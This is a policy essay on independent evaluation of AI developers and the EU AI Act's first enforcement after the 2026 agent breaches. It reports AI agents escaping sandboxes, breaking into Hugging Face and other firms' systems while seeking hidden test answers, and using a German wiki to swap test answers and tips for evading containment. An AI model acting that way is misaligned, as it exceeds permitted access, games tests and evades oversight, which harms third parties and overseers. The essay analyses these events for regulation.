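A company without a veto can still remove much of the evidence from an evaluator's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first large report under the new openness, states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing,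 but they still have to trust METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

OpenAI's terms are stricter in some respects. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they ban publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses, which could include the models most likely to cause harm before release. Transluce does not consider its access "employee-like". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

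NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which will better test whether the restrictions are temporary.

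No assessor at either company can stop a release or order a repair. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues want unresolved dangers to be reported to a government body if the company's oversight fails. The EU already has part of this route, because a signatory's Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators.

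### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors inside a company rely on its employees to explain what the records mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the communications about their dismissal had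 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo bars Apollo from publishing what employees say in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company decline to confirm something damaging. Apollo could then only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A written list of what staff may tell assessors without asking permission would protect employees better. California's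 whistleblower protection probably would not help, because it covers reports to the authorities and within the company, not to a private assessor.

### Payment and independence

An assessor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered payment to all its outside assessors and never made it depend on the results, but a critical assessor may still lose the next contract. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

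Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since listed companies pay the accountants who check their books. Auditing failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but in 2002 it restricted the other services auditors could sell them and created a board to inspect and discipline audit firms.

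Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an assessor's accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient assessor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors.

These rules would address some present concerns. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Such an offer from a company it was about to audit would raise doubts about an accounting firm's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meet accountants' standards of independence either. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

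METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which is evidence that METR can disagree with the company it assesses. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that is harder to answer. In most places, an AI developer can end an assessment and carry on without one, whereas a listed company can replace its auditor but must by law have one. Making assessment compulsory would therefore do more for independence than changing who pays for it.

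AI assessors mostly lack the agreed standards that accountants work to. An accountant's private judgement is easier to accept because another accountant would usually reach the same one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. She wants developers to publish the evidence so that researchers can argue about what it means. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her view, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

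### Scarce assessors, trade secrets and security

METR has agreed to assess OpenAI as well, although six of its 30 or so employees are already at Anthropic. Reuters found discussion of a measure that would stop evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. This would make leaks less likely but stretch a small workforce further. The shortage also matters legally because a signatory to the Code can go without outside tests if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

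Regulators could use scarce experts more carefully. Goyal and colleagues' findings suggest that ordinary testers with enough queries could handle many discrimination audits, leaving specialists free to examine models' internals and training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their expertise in consortia.

Developers reasonably fear losing trade secrets, because an assessor who learns how a company trained its best model could take that knowledge to a competitor without copying any files. Charnock and colleagues propose supervising assessors, separating them from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. These precautions make leaks less likely but do not settle what the assessor may publish, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. A regulator bound by confidentiality could receive the full report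 while the public read a redacted version.

Attackers can also target the evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident compromised sensitive information.

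Such incidents are a good reason for assessors to work at the developer's offices, where secret files can stay on the developer's machines. But the developer can also watch them there. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees do this, and a worried researcher might tell the assessors much less with a colleague in the room.

### Checking what developers tell the EU

In a November 2026 open letter, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act depend on providers' own declarations. They asked EU leaders to rely less on these declarations and to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the letter (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

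Nobody can measure the computing power behind a model from its answers, so an inspector would have to compare the developer's figure with records of its training runs and data centres.

Evaluation results are often easier to check. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at 2% of hacking tasks. An inspector reruns 200 randomly chosen tasks with the same prompt and scaffold, and the model succeeds at 12 of them. If the developer's figure were right and the tasks independent, a result that high would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such reruns. This fairly small test would give the inspector strong grounds to demand an explanation. A rerun would not show whether the developer had chosen the right tasks, and judging that takes an expert in the particular danger.

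The AI Office can evaluate models itself or appoint experts, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that developers use. The EU could pay these experts through a levy on large developers, which is how New York will fund its new office. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, but they would no longer choose the experts or decide what the experts could tell the regulator.

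## The 2026 agent breaches and the first enforcement of the EU AI Act

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine model developers, and these breaches became its first major case. By early December, the office had demanded information from both companies but had fined neither. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is only testing.

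### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office has three powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence of increasingly forceful steps.

Under Article 91, the office can send a *request for information*. It can ask for the technical file, the Model Report, test results and other evidence of compliance.

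Under Article 92, the office can carry out an *evaluation* of the model if the documents do not show whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to test the model and demand access to it, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Before August, the office relied on developers to give access voluntarily. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

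Under Article 93, the office can require a developer to meet its legal duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The developer can offer commitments to deal with the risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

The Commission can impose *fines* under Article 101 if a developer, intentionally or through negligence:

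- breaks its duties under the Act
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- refuses access for an evaluation
- fails to carry out a required measure.

The maximum fine for each of these is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for ignoring a request or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no lower maximum, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives only the €15 million or 3% figure. A developer therefore cannot reduce its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a serious breach.

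Article 93 expressly allows the office to keep a model off the European market, although Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it cannot. Scannell also said that a banned model might still be available on the internet. This objection is harder to answer, because if a developer has let people download a model's weights, a recall will not remove their copies.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent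 experts, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A safety unit of about 40 can send questions to many developers at once, but it would probably need outside help to evaluate several advanced models in the same month.

### What the agents did

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

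Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack. They had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate them from outside systems, and entered part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The Next Web reports that the models were looking for the hidden answers to a test OpenAI had set them. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship product, and another was an unreleased model.

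On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Two earlier incidents came to light in September. On 4 September, researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging test answers and tips for getting around their containment, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). A week later, other researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw.

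The public knows about these events only through voluntary disclosures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the organisations those companies' agents attacked, and government evaluators. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, but most of what is known about the cause comes from OpenAI.

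### What the Commission asked for, and when

Both companies told the Commission about their breaches before announcing them. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) quotes an official who said on 31 July that the companies would send more information and that the Commission might follow up formally.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Reports differ on what it asked. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, wrote that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were asked about safety and transparency. Euractiv, which interviewed the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported in *L'UE demande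 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the 30 or more companies were asked about copyright and that a smaller group of advanced developers was asked about safety. Euractiv's version is probably closer to the truth, and it fits Mätzler's statement that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

On safety, the Commission asked developers how they stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it still fails to reply.

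It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received safety questions in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, and it was in close contact with both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

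Uuk describes questions from the Commission to the two companies in November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These may be the October questions or another set.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December).

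| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The Record |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Axios |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches of three companies | Foo |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | European Commission |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests | Mätzler |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that it has an incident report on the German website | The Star |
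| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | European Commission |
| 14 October | The press reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Euronews |
| 4 December | The press reports that formal investigations are in preparation | Stanciuc |

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack, but it had not filed a report on RubyGems when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may interpret its duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

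The same article states that OpenAI did not report the takeover of the German website, but the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission would not disclose when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because the agents used the website in the spring and Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". If OpenAI knew at the time and waited until researchers published their findings, it would be hard to call the report prompt.

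OpenAI could reply that it had no duty to report the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, but DLA Piper (2025) says many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. Filling an almost abandoned website with messages is probably not serious harm to property. Breaking into a company's live systems might be, particularly if repairs are expensive. It could also breach data protection law if the agents reached personal data. The Code's separate heading for cybersecurity breaches may not cover such an attack either, because it fits the theft of a model better than an attack by one.

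### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's duty to report serious incidents probably does not cover the attack. The duty, in Article 55, applies to providers of models that are on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters regards this exclusion as a structural gap because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

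There are several arguments on the other side:

*The agents acted in the real world.* Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. His position makes sense as policy, but the Act's text gives it limited support. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, so a court might not treat an accidental escape as such testing.

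The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, is a released product available in Europe. The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so it would not apply to Sol if Sol was already on sale when the test took place. It might still protect the unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that it tested a different version from the one it sold, but the Commission's guidelines treat later versions as the same model.

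*Internal use may count as placing a model on the market.* The Commission told MLex that this might apply to the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, offers some support. It says that the duties on models should not apply to a developer's purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes the code for its commercial products might therefore have duties. The case is weaker for a security test, because almost any test eventually helps to improve a product, and the exemption would cover very little if that made a test essential.

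*The developer's risk management may have failed.* Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, also covers further development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to something the Act exempts.

The Commission's best argument is the one based on Sol, because it lets the Commission accept the exemption as written and depends on a fact that officials can check. The argument would not cover an agent built only on an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

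Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon. He told MLex that judging each case separately does not give companies legal certainty, and that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption is as broad as some fear. A narrow amendment could end the exemption as soon as a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system. Developers could continue their research without new paperwork, but would have to report any such access.

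Timing could also help the companies. Their duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them under Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the breaches. A developer could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued into August, such as weak containment or an overdue report, or misleading answers to its requests.

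### The same breaches under California's law

California's SB 53 avoids the argument about release, because its definition of a critical safety incident also covers models that a developer has not released. The difficulty is the level of harm:

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | What is publicly known about the breaches | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
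| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The agents escaped control, but with no reported death or injury | No |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got around their containment, but it is unclear whether they deceived the developer | Arguable |

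The breach may fall under the last category because the agents defeated a control and then attacked another company without human direction. SB 53 counts large cyberattacks of this kind among its catastrophic risks. The category excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but that exception may not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. However, the breach may not qualify, since an agent can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The German website may be a better example because the agents used it to share ways around their containment, but someone would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

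The state officials who decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold read the statute reasonably, but they would need OpenAI's internal records to rule out the last category with confidence.

The EU and California therefore leave different gaps. An unreleased model that breaks into a company's systems and causes expensive damage, but hurts nobody, could be exempt in the EU and below the threshold in California. Its developer might then have no duty to tell anyone under either AI law.

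### What disclosure about internal use could add

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. In September, OpenAI published an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting and disclosed more cases of agents taking unexpected actions. The disclosures are useful, but OpenAI chooses which cases to include.

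The confidential summaries of internal-use risk that California requires may describe what a developer expects to go wrong without listing what did. A more useful report would give, for each unreleased model that staff run as an agent:

- the tools and outside systems that it can reach
- how the developer contains it, and when someone last tested the containment
- how much of its activity the developer monitors
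- every escape or unauthorised access, including those that caused no harm.

The events of 2026 are a good argument for requiring developers to report agent escapes. OpenAI's agents used the German website in the spring and allegedly targeted RubyGems in May, weeks before they entered Hugging Face. If OpenAI had known about the earlier incidents and had to report them, officials could have asked about its containment before July. But a reporting rule helps only if the developer notices the escape, so regulators also need to know how much of an agent's activity goes unmonitored.

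Developers could protect details of their security by publishing only the number and severity of incidents and sending the rest to a regulator. In November the Commission asked for much of this information, but only from two companies and only after the breaches. If every developer of a systemic-risk model reported regularly, officials could compare them.

GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent, external investigation even when a firm reports an incident. Küsters suggests aviation as a model, since independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. An equivalent body for AI could start investigating without first deciding whether the model was on the market.

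### What the Digital Services Act suggests about pace

The closest precedent for the AI Office's work is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The DSA's duties on the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. It later opened proceedings against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

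X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, in December 2025, about two years after the proceedings began. The fine covered only part of the case. The AI Office has started at a similar speed, with formal requests in its first month and investigations possible after four or five months. If it kept to the pace of the X case, it would fine OpenAI or Anthropic around the end of 2028.

The AI cases could go faster because both companies admit the breaches happened. But much of the case against X concerned features anyone could see on its website, such as its paid blue ticks, while officials need internal logs and people who can interpret them to judge whether a developer contained its agents properly. Christoph also points out that the AI Office lacks the larger staff and years of competition law experience that the DSA team had. The Next Web adds a political obstacle, President Trump's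 threat of "substantial" tariffs on the EU after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

Two years is a long time in agent development. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's flagship in July, and by November the company had released GPT-6.2. A fine in 2028 could deter future carelessness, but it would come too late to fix the containment of the models that broke out.

Binding commitments can work much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made this commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. Under Article 93, the Commission could similarly accept commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to report every escape and have outside experts test their containment before each major hacking evaluation. The companies might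 prefer this to a long dispute about the research exemption, and the Commission would get the evidence without first winning that dispute in court.
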